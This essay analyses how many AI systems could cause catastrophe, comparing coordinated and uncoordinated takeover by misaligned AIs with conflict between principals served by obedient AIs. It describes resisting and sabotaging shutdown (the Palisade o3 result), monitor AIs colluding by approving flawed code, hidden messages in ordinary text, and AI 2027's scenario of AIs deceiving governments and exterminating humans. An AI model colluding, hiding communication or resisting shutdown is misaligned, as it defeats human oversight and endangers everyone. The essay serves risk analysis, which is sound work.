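# Three ways many AI systems could cause catastrophe: misaligned AIs acting together, misaligned AIs acting separately, and aligned AIs serving rivals

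## Background: alignment, power-seeking and one AI or many

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the possibility that advanced AI systems will kill everyone or leave humanity permanently unable to steer its own future. Researchers call either outcome an existential catastrophe because it would destroy humanity's long-term potential. The second outcome, disempowerment, need not involve any deaths, and people could even live comfortably while AI systems permanently make all the important decisions.

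In the best-known argument that AI could cause catastrophe, a single AI escapes human control and comes to dominate the world. But there may be many AI systems of roughly equal power, in which case catastrophe could happen in three ways. In the first, AIs with goals that nobody intended work together to take power from humans. In the second, such AIs pursue separate goals, and humans lose out while the AIs compete or fight. In the third, every AI does what its operator wants, and the danger comes from conflict between operators who now have far more powerful tools.

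### The argument with one system

In outline, the single-system argument has five steps:

1. Someone builds an AI that makes and carries out plans in the real world, and that beats the best humans at tasks which confer power, such as scientific research or military strategy.
2. The AI has goals that its developers did not intend.
3. Most goals are easier to reach with more money, more computing power and less interference, so the AI has a reason to seek power.
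4. The AI gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to dominate the whole world.
5. It uses that lead to disempower humanity permanently, or to wipe humanity out.

The description of the AI in step 1 follows *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), a report for the foundation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith adds another property, strategic awareness, which means that the AI's model of the world is accurate enough to predict what it would gain by holding power over people. A chess program plans very well but lacks strategic awareness.

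The argument depends heavily on step 3, which is based on instrumental convergence, the claim that certain subgoals help with many different final goals. Bales, D’Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini, in *Artificial Intelligence*, a review for the journal *Philosophy Compass*, give the example of an AI that wants only to prove mathematical theorems. Money would help it hire research assistants or pay for computers to search for proofs, so it could have a reason to seek money without being malicious or conscious.

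The claim has exceptions (an AI whose goal is to do nothing has little use for money), and critics have challenged particular subgoals. Self-improvement is doubtful because an AI that cannot control the goals of its improved successor has a reason not to improve itself. A more general worry is that developers influence an AI's goals by choosing its data and training, so what matters is whether power helps with the goals that real systems end up having, not with goals drawn at random from all possible ones. Bales and colleagues think proponents would improve the argument by saying more about which goals real systems are likely to have. That seems right, and it applies equally to the versions with many AIs.

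An AI that seeks power may not get it, but the same review lists three ways it might succeed. First, it might be capable enough to out-invent and outmanoeuvre everyone else. Second, because software is easy to copy, there might be so many AIs that they could seize power if they cooperated. Third, people might hand power over because the systems are useful, as an army does when it lets software control its drones.

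Carlsmith thinks usefulness would be reason enough for people to release an AI with these tendencies. He imagines genetically engineered chimpanzees, cleverer than any human, who will design vaccines or win elections for whoever rewards them, but who would seize power if they saw a good opening. During a pandemic, people would find it very hard to leave the chimps in the laboratory, even knowing the danger, and anyone who refused to use them would fall behind rivals who did. An AI that wants to be deployed also has a reason to behave well while its developers are testing it. In 2021, Carlsmith put the chance of a catastrophe of this general kind by 2070 at about 5%, and a year later he raised it to more than 10%. He calls the estimate subjective and highly unstable, and both figures predate ChatGPT.

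### What "aligned" means

Step 2 requires a definition of what it means for an AI to have the right goals. The narrowest one in common use comes from Paul Christiano, a researcher who helped develop the training of AI systems on human feedback. Christiano told AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, that a system is intent-aligned if it is trying to do what its users want, and misaligned if it is not. The user may be a person, a company or a state. More generally, whoever an AI acts on behalf of is called its principal.

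The definition concerns what the AI is trying to do, not how well it does it. Carlsmith gives the example of an AI designed to make money on the stock market that loses money because it misjudged a share price. He counts this as a failure of competence. It would be misalignment if the AI had been pursuing something other than the designer's profit. He compares misalignment to an employee stealing from the company rather than giving a bad presentation.

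An AI can also be intent-aligned when its principal's wishes are bad. Suppose a general invading a neighbouring country asks an AI for the quickest way to cut off that country's electricity in midwinter. The AI draws up a plan, makes sure the general understands it, and carries it out exactly. The AI is intent-aligned, even though people in the other country freeze. Carlsmith notes that designers' intentions might not be good, and he treats "making AI go well" as a much broader challenge than making AI behave as its designers intend. His report leaves most of that broader challenge aside. It is harder to leave aside when many AIs serve many principals, because an AI aligned with one party can be used to harm another.

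### Two ways to end up with the wrong goal

A modern AI acquires its goals through training rather than from code that developers write line by line. In reinforcement learning, one of the central training methods, the developer sets up a reward signal that scores the system's attempts at a task, and training adjusts the system to score higher. This can go wrong in two places.

Outer misalignment occurs when the training objective itself is wrong. Bales and colleagues describe a system trained to play a boat-racing video game. Its developers wanted it to win and rewarded it for in-game points, which seemed like a reasonable proxy for winning. Instead of racing, the system steered the boat in circles, which let it collect points indefinitely.

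Inner misalignment occurs when the objective is fine but the system learns some other goal that happened to score well during training. In another experiment from the same review, researchers trained a system to collect virtual apples and avoid attacks by monsters. Shields helped against the monsters, so the system learned to pick up shields. When the researchers moved it to a world with no monsters, it went on picking up shields, which was now a waste of effort. (The review calls these two failures reward misspecification and goal misgeneralisation. The terms do not match outer and inner misalignment exactly, but they are close enough here.)

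Both examples are harmless, but the differences between them would matter in a more capable system. A developer can in principle catch an outer failure in advance by examining what the objective rewards. This will not catch an inner failure, because the objective is correct and the problem appears only when the system meets something new. An outer failure also leads the AI to pursue a distorted version of something its developers asked for, such as points, sales or approval, whereas an inner failure could lead it to pursue almost any goal that training happened to favour.

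### One AI or many

The terms in step 4 come from *Superintelligence* (2014) by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He defined a decisive strategic advantage as enough technological and other advantages to achieve complete world domination. In a unipolar outcome, one agent shapes the future more or less alone. In a multipolar outcome, several agents of comparable power shape it through cooperation or conflict.

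World domination is hard to achieve. In *Superintelligence 7*, Katja Grace (2014) hosted an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, where one reader suggested that the United States could have dominated the world in 1945, when only it had atom bombs. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recently survived losing a very large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany, so losing a few cities would hardly have defeated it. Grace added that even if the United States as a whole could have dominated the world, a small group inside it would have struggled to.

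In the same discussion, Christiano considered an AI project with a budget of a billion dollars. If it became 1,000 times as productive, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries, and at 10,000 times it would account for only a modest fraction of world output. Another participant objected that a project need not outproduce the world if it can control the armies or steal faster than the economy grows. Christiano thought it more likely that others would confiscate a dominant firm's assets by force than that the firm would succeed in stealing on that scale. His figures are out of date, since a project with a hundred times the budget would need only a hundredth of the productivity increase to reach the same size. His conclusion depends less on the numbers. He thought very fast changes in capability could produce a decisive advantage, especially if they surprised most of the world,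 but without such changes he saw little reason to treat AI as exceptional.

The pace of progress therefore matters. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) uses numbered levels to illustrate AI capability. Supporters of racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI) seem to assume that at some level an AI can overpower every AI one level below it. If progress is more continuous, no single step is decisive, and the leader may have to reach level 30 while its competitors are still at level 15 to overpower them. Competitors who can steal the leader's model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI) may never fall that far behind.

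Carlsmith separates the speed of "take-off" from its concentration. Take-off is the climb from lower to much riskier capabilities, and concentration is whether one actor ends up far ahead of everyone else. Both gradual and fast progress could leave either one actor far ahead or several close together. But speed and concentration are connected, because when progress is rapid, a lead of a few months can become a much larger gap in ability.

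Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein, in *The polarity problem*, turn the importance of the lead into an inequality. They suppose that the first sufficiently powerful AI will try to disable every potential rival, and that the second will try to mount a defence before the attack comes. Let *A* be the time needed to plan and execute an attack, *D* the time needed for a defence, and *L* the lag between the first AI and the second. The outcome is unipolar when

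*A* < *L* + *D*

The defender starts *L* later than the attacker, so it has to be faster just to finish at the same time. In one worked example, the lag averages 60 units of time, an attack takes 6 and a defence takes 3, and a unipolar outcome is almost certain. In another, the lag is 15, an attack takes 30 and a defence takes 3, and the probability of a unipolar outcome drops to about 0.3%. These numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. The model also makes the large assumption that the first AI will attack as soon as it can. But it shows why the number of developers matters, because the lag is likely to be shorter when there are more of them.

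In late 2026 several developers have models of similar strength. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores on the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmarks. In entries dated between 9 and 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on ARC-AGI-2, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon 94.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 93.8%. But models that score this close to 100% can still differ in ability. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 33.2% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 26.2% on a test of reasoning over professional documents. Scores from one autumn do not show how long the leaders will stay this close.

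If they did stay close, step 4 of the single-system argument would fail, but humans would not necessarily be safe. Carlsmith points out that no single human or human institution rules the world, yet chimpanzees are still powerless. His own version of the argument does not require a decisive strategic advantage. It depends on whether the combined power-seeking of misaligned AIs leaves humans with no power.

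Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively judge that many AIs would be safer than one. If one AI in ten is aligned with humanity and a single AI defeats all the others, there is a 10% chance that the winner is aligned. If a large population of AIs survives instead, about a tenth of them will almost certainly be on humanity's side, and humans might also gain influence by joining coalitions, as small states do. They accept that humans could still become a "civilian casualty" if the AIs fight long wars.

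The thought experiment has two further weaknesses. First, it assumes that each AI's alignment is independent of the others'. If the AIs share methods and training data, they may all turn out aligned or all misaligned, and a population of thousands then offers little more safety than a single system. Second, it concerns AIs aligned with humanity as a whole, whereas an intent-aligned AI serves its principal. Every AI could therefore be intent-aligned without any of them being aligned with humanity as a whole.

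## The three cases defined and their premises compared

It helps to have short names for the three cases, so call them the coordinated case, the uncoordinated case and the aligned case.

### Definitions and premises

In the coordinated case, several misaligned AIs work together to take power from humans, and humans permanently lose the ability to steer their own future. No single member of the group could have managed it alone. The argument goes:

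1. Some group of AIs could together overpower humans and any AIs that stayed on the humans' side.
2. Every AI that the group needs is misaligned, and more power would help it reach its goals.
3. These AIs can coordinate despite human efforts to stop them.
4. Each expects to do better by joining the others than by staying obedient or by making a bargain with humans.
5. Once the group has won, humans have no way to take power back.

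In the uncoordinated case, several misaligned AIs seek power separately, and none of them counts on help from another. They may end up fighting, trading or ignoring one another, but humans permanently lose control whatever happens between the AIs. The argument goes:

1. Humans rely on a number of powerful AIs, both to run important systems and to keep one another in check.
2. So many of these AIs are misaligned that the loyal ones could not contain the rest.
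3. Each misaligned AI has reason to seek power even without help.
4. They do so close enough together that humans cannot deal with one before the next.
5. Nothing in the AIs' later dealings with one another returns power to humans.

In the aligned case, every AI powerful enough to affect the outcome is intent-aligned, and a conflict between principals kills everyone or leaves humanity permanently unable to steer its future. The argument goes:

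1. Each powerful AI does what its principal wants.
2. The principals want incompatible things, and at least one of them will use force or run a serious risk of war.
3. They fail to reach a settlement.
4. Advanced AI makes the conflict far more destructive than earlier ones, or makes the winner's rule far harder to end.
5. The damage, or the winner's rule, is permanent.

Premise 3 of the aligned case often involves a bargaining failure, meaning that some agreement would have left every party better off than the conflict did. But there may be no such agreement if a ruler wants conquest for its own sake, because that ruler might refuse any offer the other side would be willing to make. Premise 5 covers two different outcomes. If one ruler wins and holds power forever, a human still steers the future, but everyone else has lost the ability to do so.

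| Premise | Coordinated case | Uncoordinated case | Aligned case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which AIs must be misaligned? | Every AI that the takeover needs | Enough that the loyal AIs cannot contain the rest | None |
| Must the misalignment be correlated? | Not by definition, but the case is unlikely without it unless a few AIs are enough | Not by definition, but the case is unlikely without it unless a few AIs are enough | No |
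| Must the AIs be able and willing to coordinate? | Yes, both | No | No |
| Must they act within the same period? | Yes, though AIs that can coordinate can also agree on a time | Yes, before humans can correct the earlier failures | No, the principals decide when to fight |
| What human conflict is required? | None, though rivalry could weaken the response | None, though a war could set it off | A serious conflict between principals |
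| Why can humans not recover? | The AIs jointly control the means of force and production | Defeating one AI still leaves the others in control | Everyone is dead, civilisation cannot rebuild, or nobody can remove the winner |

Correlation matters because independent failures rarely happen all at once. If five AIs each had an independent one-in-ten chance of being misaligned, the chance that all five were misaligned would be one in 100,000.

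The aligned case depends only on the premises in the last two rows. Perfect intent alignment would rule out the other two cases but not this one. But people have fought wars for thousands of years without ending humanity's prospects, so anyone who argues that this case would be catastrophic has to explain why the results would be permanent this time.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two mechanisms that could make concentrated power permanent. The first is a loyal automated army and bureaucracy, which would free a dictator from relying on soldiers and officials who could refuse orders. The second is growth that keeps speeding up. If two countries follow the same growth path a year apart and output doubles every year, the leader always has twice the follower's output. But if the first doubling takes a year, the second six months and the third three months, the gap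 widens. The leader has twice the follower's output when the follower starts, nearly three times as much six months later, and almost five times as much three months after that. The leader could then turn a temporary lead into lasting dominance even though both countries follow the same growth path.

Carlsmith doubts that the real world would follow such a simple model. He thinks practical complications make it much less clear how large an advantage a small lead would produce. His doubt weakens the argument that one winner could rule permanently, but not the argument that a war could kill everyone.

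### Carlsmith's account of power-seeking by several AIs

Carlsmith distinguishes coordinated from uncoordinated power-seeking in a series of essays he began in 2025. In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, he says that an AI has "gone rogue" when it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, for example by resisting shutdown, lying about its abilities, acquiring resources without permission, or helping another AI that is doing these things. A "loss of control" is the extreme version, in which rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet and humans are sidelined or dead. He prefers this term to "AI takeover", which suggests one organised attempt, because humans could also lose control in a much messier way, with different AIs going rogue for different reasons.

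In the next essay, Carlsmith asks when going rogue would be rational for an AI, which he thinks his own 2021 report was too vague about. The AI has to prefer its best rogue plan to its best alternative, even if power would be useful to it. His example is an employee who could try to steal $10 million by hacking the payment system. She has a 50% chance of getting away with it, but she would have to lie, leave her old life, and go on the run. Whether she tries depends on how much she wants the money, how much she minds lying and stealing, how much she fears getting caught, and how happy she is in her job.

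In symbols, let *p* be the chance of success, *V* the value of the power gained, *C* the cost of what the AI must do to get it, *F* the cost of failure, and *S* the value of the best option that does not involve going rogue. Carlsmith makes the comparison in words and does not assume that an AI calculates this precisely, but an AI that did would go rogue when

*p*(*V* − *C*) − (1 − *p*)*F* > *S*

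A single AI that could take over the world very easily would be nearly certain to succeed, so the consequences of failure would hardly affect its decision. It would also have many ways to succeed, so it could probably find one that it has few objections to. Its decision would then depend only on whether it values ruling the world more than its best alternative. When takeover is harder, an AI with some use for power might reasonably decide not to seek it.

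Having many AIs complicates the calculation. A member of a coalition has to share the gains, which lowers *V*, and its chance of success depends on whether the others join and keep to the agreement. An AI acting alone keeps whatever it wins but has to overcome resistance by itself. Carlsmith points out that the simple version still applies if a group of AIs could very easily coordinate to take over, or if each AI could very easily go rogue without help and the combined effect would disempower humans.

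### Global vulnerability conditions

Carlsmith uses "global vulnerability condition" for a situation in which humanity's hold on power depends on some mix of humans' success in limiting what their AIs can do and the AIs' choice not to seek power even when they have a real chance of getting it. A local vulnerability is less serious. For example, an AI might be able to manipulate its own training to keep its goals from changing, but be unable to escape or take over the world.

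Vulnerability does not mean anything will go wrong. Carlsmith compares it to running a scientific experiment next to a supervolcano. The volcano has to stay quiet, but it might do so without any precautions.

He then sorts vulnerabilities by how many AIs would have to seek power. Power-seeking is unilateral if one AI is enough and multilateral if it takes several. Multilateral power-seeking can be coordinated or uncoordinated. If an AI that monitors another recognises a dangerous action and colludes with the other AI by approving it, the two are coordinating. The failures are uncoordinated if company A's best model goes rogue, people ask company B's best model to help stop it, and B's model then goes rogue too, without helping A's model or expecting help from it.

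Carlsmith thinks the world might well avoid a single AI with a decisive strategic advantage, but he is less hopeful about avoiding the multilateral vulnerabilities. To restrain a superintelligent AI, people would probably need other very capable AIs to monitor it, test it and secure the computers it runs on. If those AIs joined the one they were guarding, or stopped working for humans, the safeguard would fail.

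Another possible safeguard is to have an AI without long-term goals check code for hidden vulnerabilities, since the task does not obviously require such goals. People could also rely on ordinary software they can verify, and some kinds of defence might be easy enough for weaker systems to hold off stronger ones. Carlsmith still expects the default path to superintelligent AI to lead to some kind of global vulnerability.

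The argument is persuasive that AIs could have the opportunity to seize power, because people who use many AIs to guard one AI come to depend on the guards. But an AI with that opportunity may not want to seize power, and the argument gives little reason to think it would. The many-system arguments therefore need further premises.

### What a story with several AIs has to explain

According to Carlsmith, a many-system story needs a reason why all the *relevant* AIs are misaligned, not just one. If company A's AI needs help from company B's to succeed, and company B trains its AI quite differently, B's AI may well stay loyal. This is less reassuring if both companies use similar methods. Copies of one model are very likely to share its faults, and Carlsmith thinks faults are probably also somewhat correlated across model generations and companies.

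The coordinated case needs three further explanations. The first is why the AIs are able to coordinate, given that people might monitor their messages. The second is why coordination would benefit them, since AIs with different goals would have to make a deal and divide the gains. The third is why they would cooperate against humans instead of reaching an arrangement with some group of humans that left those humans with a meaningful share of power.

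Carlsmith asks why a large group of people doesn't get together to steal everything a man called Bob owns. Morality and the law are part of the answer, but so are the difficulty of organising the theft, the small share each thief would get, and the lack of any special reason to pick on Bob. Humanity is a much richer target than Bob, which weakens the point about small shares. It is still unclear why AIs would target humans in particular, especially if another AI would be an easier or more valuable target.

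The uncoordinated case doesn't assume any agreement among the AIs, but it has to explain why they would go rogue at around the same time. If they do so years apart, humans may catch the first and fix the cause before the second acts. Carlsmith suggests that a war, a natural disaster or some other breakdown of social order could make power-seeking more attractive to many AIs at once, because each would have a better chance of success.

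One AI's attempt could also prompt other misaligned AIs to act. The attempt might cause a general crisis, or the AI might be caught, leading to tighter controls that would leave the others worse off if they waited. The others might also want a share of whatever the first AI was gaining.

How close together the failures must be depends on how quickly humans can fix them. If one AI goes rogue each month and people detect and remove each within a week, two will rarely be active at once, but if each can hide for two years, about 24 will be. The AIs therefore do not have to revolt on the same day, and the timing premise is easier to meet when failures are slow or hidden.

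### Where the aligned case fits

Carlsmith's scheme covers the coordinated and uncoordinated cases but not the aligned case, because all of his categories describe rogue AIs and an AI that does what its principal wants is not rogue. His examples of AIs that have not gone rogue are one that tries to destroy the world because a doomsday cult built it to do so, and an AI general that invades another country because a dictator wanted it to.

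Carlsmith's omission is deliberate, because by "safety" he means only safety from loss of control, which leaves out misuse. He says the alignment problem can be solved even if a totalitarian regime mainly uses superintelligent AI for bad purposes. A reader asked whether alignment would count as unsolved if AIs tried to help their users but people missed out on the benefits through misuse or catastrophic failures of coordination. Carlsmith replied that his definition requires only access to the benefits. People could therefore solve alignment in his sense and still destroy themselves in a war.

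*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) uses a different classification, which includes the aligned case. It distinguishes miscoordination, in which AIs with the same goal fail to cooperate; conflict, in which AIs with different goals fail to cooperate; and collusion, in which AIs cooperate in unwanted ways, such as fixing prices in a market or hiding messages in ordinary-looking text. The goals may belong to the AIs or to the people who deployed them, so conflict includes both two obedient AIs serving enemy states and two misaligned AIs fighting over territory.

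This makes the classification more useful for studying how AIs interact than for deciding what would prevent a catastrophe. Better alignment might stop the misaligned AIs from fighting, but it would do nothing to reconcile the two states.

### Borderline examples

**Many copies of one model.** A thousand copies of a model that take over together could count as one AI or as a thousand. Carlsmith counts each copy of the weights as a separate AI, so he would normally treat this as coordinated power-seeking. He makes an exception if a single copy escapes and copies itself, because the loss of control stems from one AI. He admits that the rule has odd results, since one conversation with a chatbot might involve several copies and so count as several AIs.

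*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) proposes counting AIs by their goals when assigning legal liability. Its example is a pair of identical twins, Anna and Betty, where Anna gets the blame whenever either does something wrong. If Betty doesn't care about Anna, punishing Anna will not deter Betty, so the law should treat them as two agents. But if each twin is happy as long as either gets what she wants, Anna will gladly take the punishment while Betty carries on, so the law should treat them as one agent and punish both. Counted this way, a thousand copies with one shared goal are a single AI, and a takeover by them belongs to the single-system argument.

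Copies of a model may not share a goal. If each copy wants power for itself, they are rivals, as clones of a selfish person would be. Arbel and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment in which Palisade Research, an AI safety group, tested whether models would let themselves be shut down. In the initial runs, OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100. Models that already resisted shutdown resisted more when the prompt added that this was the model's only copy and that it would never run again. Arbel and colleagues take this to suggest that some models care about their copies. The evidence is weak, because the new wording also made the shutdown sound more serious, and a model that resists shutdown less when copies exist might still refuse to conspire with them.

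The coordination premise determines how to classify this example, whether the copies count as one AI or many. Copies that share a goal don't need to bargain, but they may still need to communicate, which people can try to prevent. Copies with selfish goals would have to make deals, as unrelated AIs would.

Suppose one AI reviews another's code and notices a hidden flaw that would let the AI that wrote it escape. The reviewer approves the code because it expects the other AI to return the favour later, although the two have never communicated about it. Carlsmith would still call this coordination, because AIs can coordinate by anticipating each other's behaviour. If the reviewer had missed the flaw, there would be no coordination, even though the other AI would benefit just as much.

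Two AIs are coordinating if each acts partly because of what it expects the other to do for it. A rebellion that spreads is harder to classify. One AI might start it alone, and others might join because they expect to be on the winning side. Carlsmith says this case is not clearly one or the other but resembles an uncoordinated takeover, since the AIs need not have communicated beforehand. It seems more accurate to say that the takeover starts uncoordinated and becomes coordinated when the others join. Under either description, monitoring the AIs' messages would not be enough to prevent it.

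**A world with some aligned and some misaligned AIs.** Having some aligned AIs does not guarantee safety. Carlsmith allows for a loss of control in which humans and "more benign AIs" try to correct the problem and fail. The premise about which AIs must be misaligned depends on their relative power rather than their number. An aligned AI at another company matters only if the rogue AIs need its help or it could stop them.

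The danger also depends on which jobs the AIs already hold. A few misaligned AIs commanding armies could be more dangerous than thousands answering customer complaints. At one extreme, Carlsmith imagines a rogue AI that starts out confined to a laboratory with almost no power. At the other, AIs already run the companies, courts and armies when some of them go rogue.

Human rivalry can worsen a catastrophe caused by misaligned AIs. For example, one country's military AIs might go rogue while a rival country has loyal AIs that could help. The rival's government holds them back, hoping to see its enemy collapse, and by the time it changes its mind the rogue AIs are too strong. A mixed example like this belongs to the aligned case if the catastrophe would still have happened had every misaligned AI been replaced with one that obeys its principal. Here it would not have happened, so this is a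 failure of alignment.

When an AI obeys a principal who wants to seize power, the AI gains power because its principal wants it to. The premise that the AI is misaligned is therefore false, even if the principal plans to rule the whole world. The conflict is between the principal and everyone who would resist, and it could take place inside one country. The classification could change partway through. In Carlsmith's example, an AI general controls a dictator's army, and the AI has gone rogue if it refuses to return control when the dictator asks.

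It can also be unclear who the principal is. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* lists backdoors and instructions from insiders among the ways someone might take over an automated army. Suppose an engineer secretly trains an army's AI to obey the engineer, then uses it to overthrow the government. This coup belongs to the aligned case because the AI is doing what the engineer intended, even though it looks misaligned to the government, which believed the AI was working for it.

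## Misaligned AIs that act together

Misaligned AIs would act together only if they were able to cooperate and each expected to gain more by cooperating than by staying loyal to humans. Copies or close relatives of one model might cooperate simply because they want the same thing, while AIs with different goals might make a deal. People have a better chance of breaking up a deal than an alliance based on shared goals, because they can offer one of the parties something better.

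### Shared goals

AI 2027, a widely read scenario that former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in 2025, contains examples of both. It describes two fictional companies, OpenBrain in the United States and DeepCent in China, racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human.

AI 2027 describes a scenario in which a company called OpenBrain runs 300,000 copies of a misaligned model, Agent-4. The individual copies don't mind being shut down, which happens routinely in their work, but the collective tries to survive and gain influence. It designs a successor, Agent-5, whose one goal is to make the world safe for Agent-4. OpenBrain then has three older models monitor Agent-5. Two are obsolete, and the third is Agent-4, which colludes with Agent-5. Agent-4 and Agent-5 don't need to bargain because they already share the same goals.

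Kokotajlo has suggested that if AIs form factions, they will group by base model. A company produces a base model in its main training run, then adjusts it for different jobs through further training or written instructions. If the adjustments don't change the model's deepest values, two AIs with the same base model will have the same goals, even if one runs a factory and the other manages missile defence. Perhaps three to ten companies could afford to train such models, so there would be only a few factions, and they could make treaties with each other, as countries do.

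That would be bad for humans, because a faction whose members all want the same thing doesn't need markets, courts or elections, which now give weaker parties some protection. Factions can also agree more easily when there are few of them. Five factions form only 10 pairs that could come into conflict, while a thousand form 499,500. If every adjusted copy had its own values, humans might find more potential allies. Kokotajlo still thought that making AIs' values more diverse on purpose might help only a little, and only if a long chain of assumptions held.

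Copies of a model can have different instructions. Arbel and colleagues imagine two copies of Claude, one booking a flight to Istanbul and the other a flight to Copenhagen. But two employees can book different flights without being rivals, so the example doesn't show whether the copies would side with each other in a serious conflict. That depends on how deeply the later adjustments change a model, which is partly an empirical question.

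### Why AIs might bargain better than people

To act together, AIs with different goals have to agree on who gets what, and then make sure that everyone keeps to the agreement. People often fail at the second part. A government can promise not to attack, but its neighbour can't directly check what its leaders intend. An AI's intentions are somewhere in its code and weights, which another AI could in principle inspect. In practice, the inspecting AI would have to understand what it saw and know that no second version of the first AI was hidden elsewhere.

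AIs might also negotiate faster than people. *Cooperation with and between AGIs* (2022) gives the example of a blogger who wants to use a copyrighted picture but gives up because asking for permission takes too long. AIs could standardise the request and get a price within seconds. They might exchange richer messages too. An AI could send a function that recognises instances of a messy concept, instead of the single word a person would use.

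The AIs could go further and merge. In *trade or merge?*, the computer engineer Wei Dai (2008) compared them to two companies that want to cooperate. Companies that trade have to haggle and enforce contracts, and they miss some opportunities because each knows things the other doesn't. A merger avoids some of these problems but makes it harder to keep managers and staff working in the owners' interests. Dai thought merging might suit AIs much better than it suits companies, because two AIs could create a third to pursue their combined goals.

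The usual way to combine goals is a weighted sum. If *U*<sub>A</sub> and *U*<sub>B</sub> measure how well an outcome satisfies each of the two AIs, the successor maximises

*wU*<sub>A</sub> + (1 − *w*)*U*<sub>B</sub>

where the weight *w* is between 0 and 1 and reflects A's bargaining power. Suppose there is a fixed stock of resources, and each AI's satisfaction rises with the square root of its share, so that extra resources matter less and less. Equal weights then give each AI half. Weights of two-thirds and one-third give a split of 80 to 20. But if satisfaction rises in direct proportion to resources, the successor will give everything to whichever AI has the larger weight. AIs with goals like that would have to write the shares into the agreement themselves.

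In a later post, *Strategic implications of AIs’ ability to coordinate at low cost*, Dai replied to the economist Robin Hanson, who had argued that humans could live among far more capable robots much as pensioners live in a foreign country. Humans would be safe as long as the laws protecting their property were the same ones the robots used to keep the peace among themselves. Dai's reply was that AIs able to merge would not need laws to keep the peace, so they would have no reason of their own to preserve the laws that humans depend on.

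He also concluded that if merging helps AIs a lot, the AIs that are safest for humans would be at a disadvantage against the rest. These are corrigible AIs, which let humans shut them down or change them. An AI that humans can't correct would have little reason to merge with a corrigible one, since humans could then switch off the merged AI.

Current AIs can't merge in this way, and they don't contain an explicit formula for their goals that could be added to another AI's. Two AIs that built a joint successor would also have to solve the alignment problem for themselves, or the successor might betray them both. AIs will probably get better at coordinating gradually, so there could be a period when some are capable enough to try it but not to avoid getting caught.

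General ability also doesn't guarantee skill at cooperating. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) points out that when other capable agents respond to everything a system does, each move changes the problem it faces. An AI that developed in isolation could be brilliant at physics but poor at holding an alliance together. This is less of an obstacle for AIs that have learned by working in large teams, as Agent-4 does in the story.

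### Why the AIs might leave humans out

One proposal for controlling misaligned AIs is to play them off against each other. If they don't share human goals, they probably don't share each other's either, so people could put them in situations where each does best by betraying the rest. Thane Ruthenis argues in *A common sense case for mutually misaligned AGIs allying* that the AIs would ally against humans anyway.

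Ruthenis starts from the idea that there are many ways to reason badly, but that reasoners become more alike as they improve. A very capable AI could therefore predict what another would do by working out what it would do itself, and the two could join a conspiracy without communicating. Suppose two criminals have agreed to tell the police that they were at a café. If they know each other well enough, they will also give matching answers about what they ate. A third accomplice who knows them less well will get the details wrong, even though nobody set out to betray him, and humans would be in his position.

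This seems to me the weakest part of the case.

Two AIs could reason equally well and still disagree about how to divide the gains. If each thinks it deserves 60%, predicting the other's demand doesn't settle which should accept less.

Like Dai, Ruthenis expects the AIs to build a joint successor, and adds that humans couldn't take part because people who had failed to solve alignment couldn't check whether the successor served them. The AIs could explain how to check, but none of them would gain from adding another party to the deal, and a false explanation might fool people anyway. Even if humans banned the AIs from talking to each other, the AIs might hide messages in ordinary text or code.

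The "common sense" part of the argument doesn't depend on any of this. Oligarchs who hate each other still exploit the same population, ruthless executives unite against outsiders, and rival colonial powers made deals that harmed native peoples. Ruthenis thinks this happens because the powerful talk to each other more often and more easily than to the weak. Suppose humans make one AI a good offer and arrange to meet again next week. Before then, that AI has thousands of exchanges with its rival, which learns of the offer and makes a better one. Humans also have less to offer, since a small reward today means little to an AI that is negotiating over a galaxy.

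Easy communication would help the AIs act together, but rivals who talk constantly still go to war. The weakest party can also be the ally that asks for the least. Humans might settle for the Earth and a guarantee of safety, a small concession for an AI that wants the stars, while a rival AI might want half the stars. Ruthenis's point about checking is the best answer to this argument. Humans can't rely on an AI's offer if they can't tell whether it will honour it, and the AI has the same problem if it can't trust humans.

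### The treaty in AI 2027

AI 2027 has two endings, which split when a committee decides whether to keep using Agent-4 despite signs that it is misaligned. An American AI and a Chinese AI make a secret treaty in both endings, but only the "race" ending has both AIs misaligned.

In that ending the committee votes to continue, and Agent-4 builds Agent-5. By 2028 Agent-5 has become a trusted adviser to the American government. DeepCent-2, the Chinese AI, recognises what Agent-5 is doing because it would do the same. Their goals differ somewhat, but they agree to support each other's interests against the humans. Agent-5 warns the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and the Chinese AIs give Beijing the same warning about America. Both countries respond by giving their AIs more control over weapons and factories.

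In 2029 the AIs propose a peace deal in which each country replaces its AI with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1. Its goals are a compromise between those of the two misaligned AIs, though it supposedly wants everyone to flourish. In 2030, when humans are in the way of its expansion, it wipes them out.

In the scenario, two AIs that don't trust each other could make the exchange by replacing their systems gradually and monitoring each other. If one side cheats when the replacement is 30% complete, it has to fight the 30% of its own infrastructure that already runs the successor, as well as everything its rival has. Either side could hide a few data centres, but once most of its infrastructure runs the successor, its own systems will search for them.

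In the "slowdown" ending of AI 2027, OpenBrain stops using Agent-4 and eventually builds an aligned AI called Safer-4. The misaligned DeepCent-2 then approaches Safer-4 without the Chinese government's knowledge. Because Safer-4 and the United States are stronger, their deal gives Safer-4 most of the resources in space and DeepCent-2 the rest. DeepCent-2 is also willing to let the United States overthrow the Chinese government in exchange for a few per cent more of those resources. It tells Beijing only about a decoy peace treaty, while Safer-4 reports the whole conversation to the White House.

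Only the race ending shows misaligned AIs acting together. In the slowdown ending, some humans keep control, though possibly just the small committee that commands the AIs. This ending also suggests a problem for the coordinated case, because a misaligned AI gets what it wants by making a deal with the humans' side.

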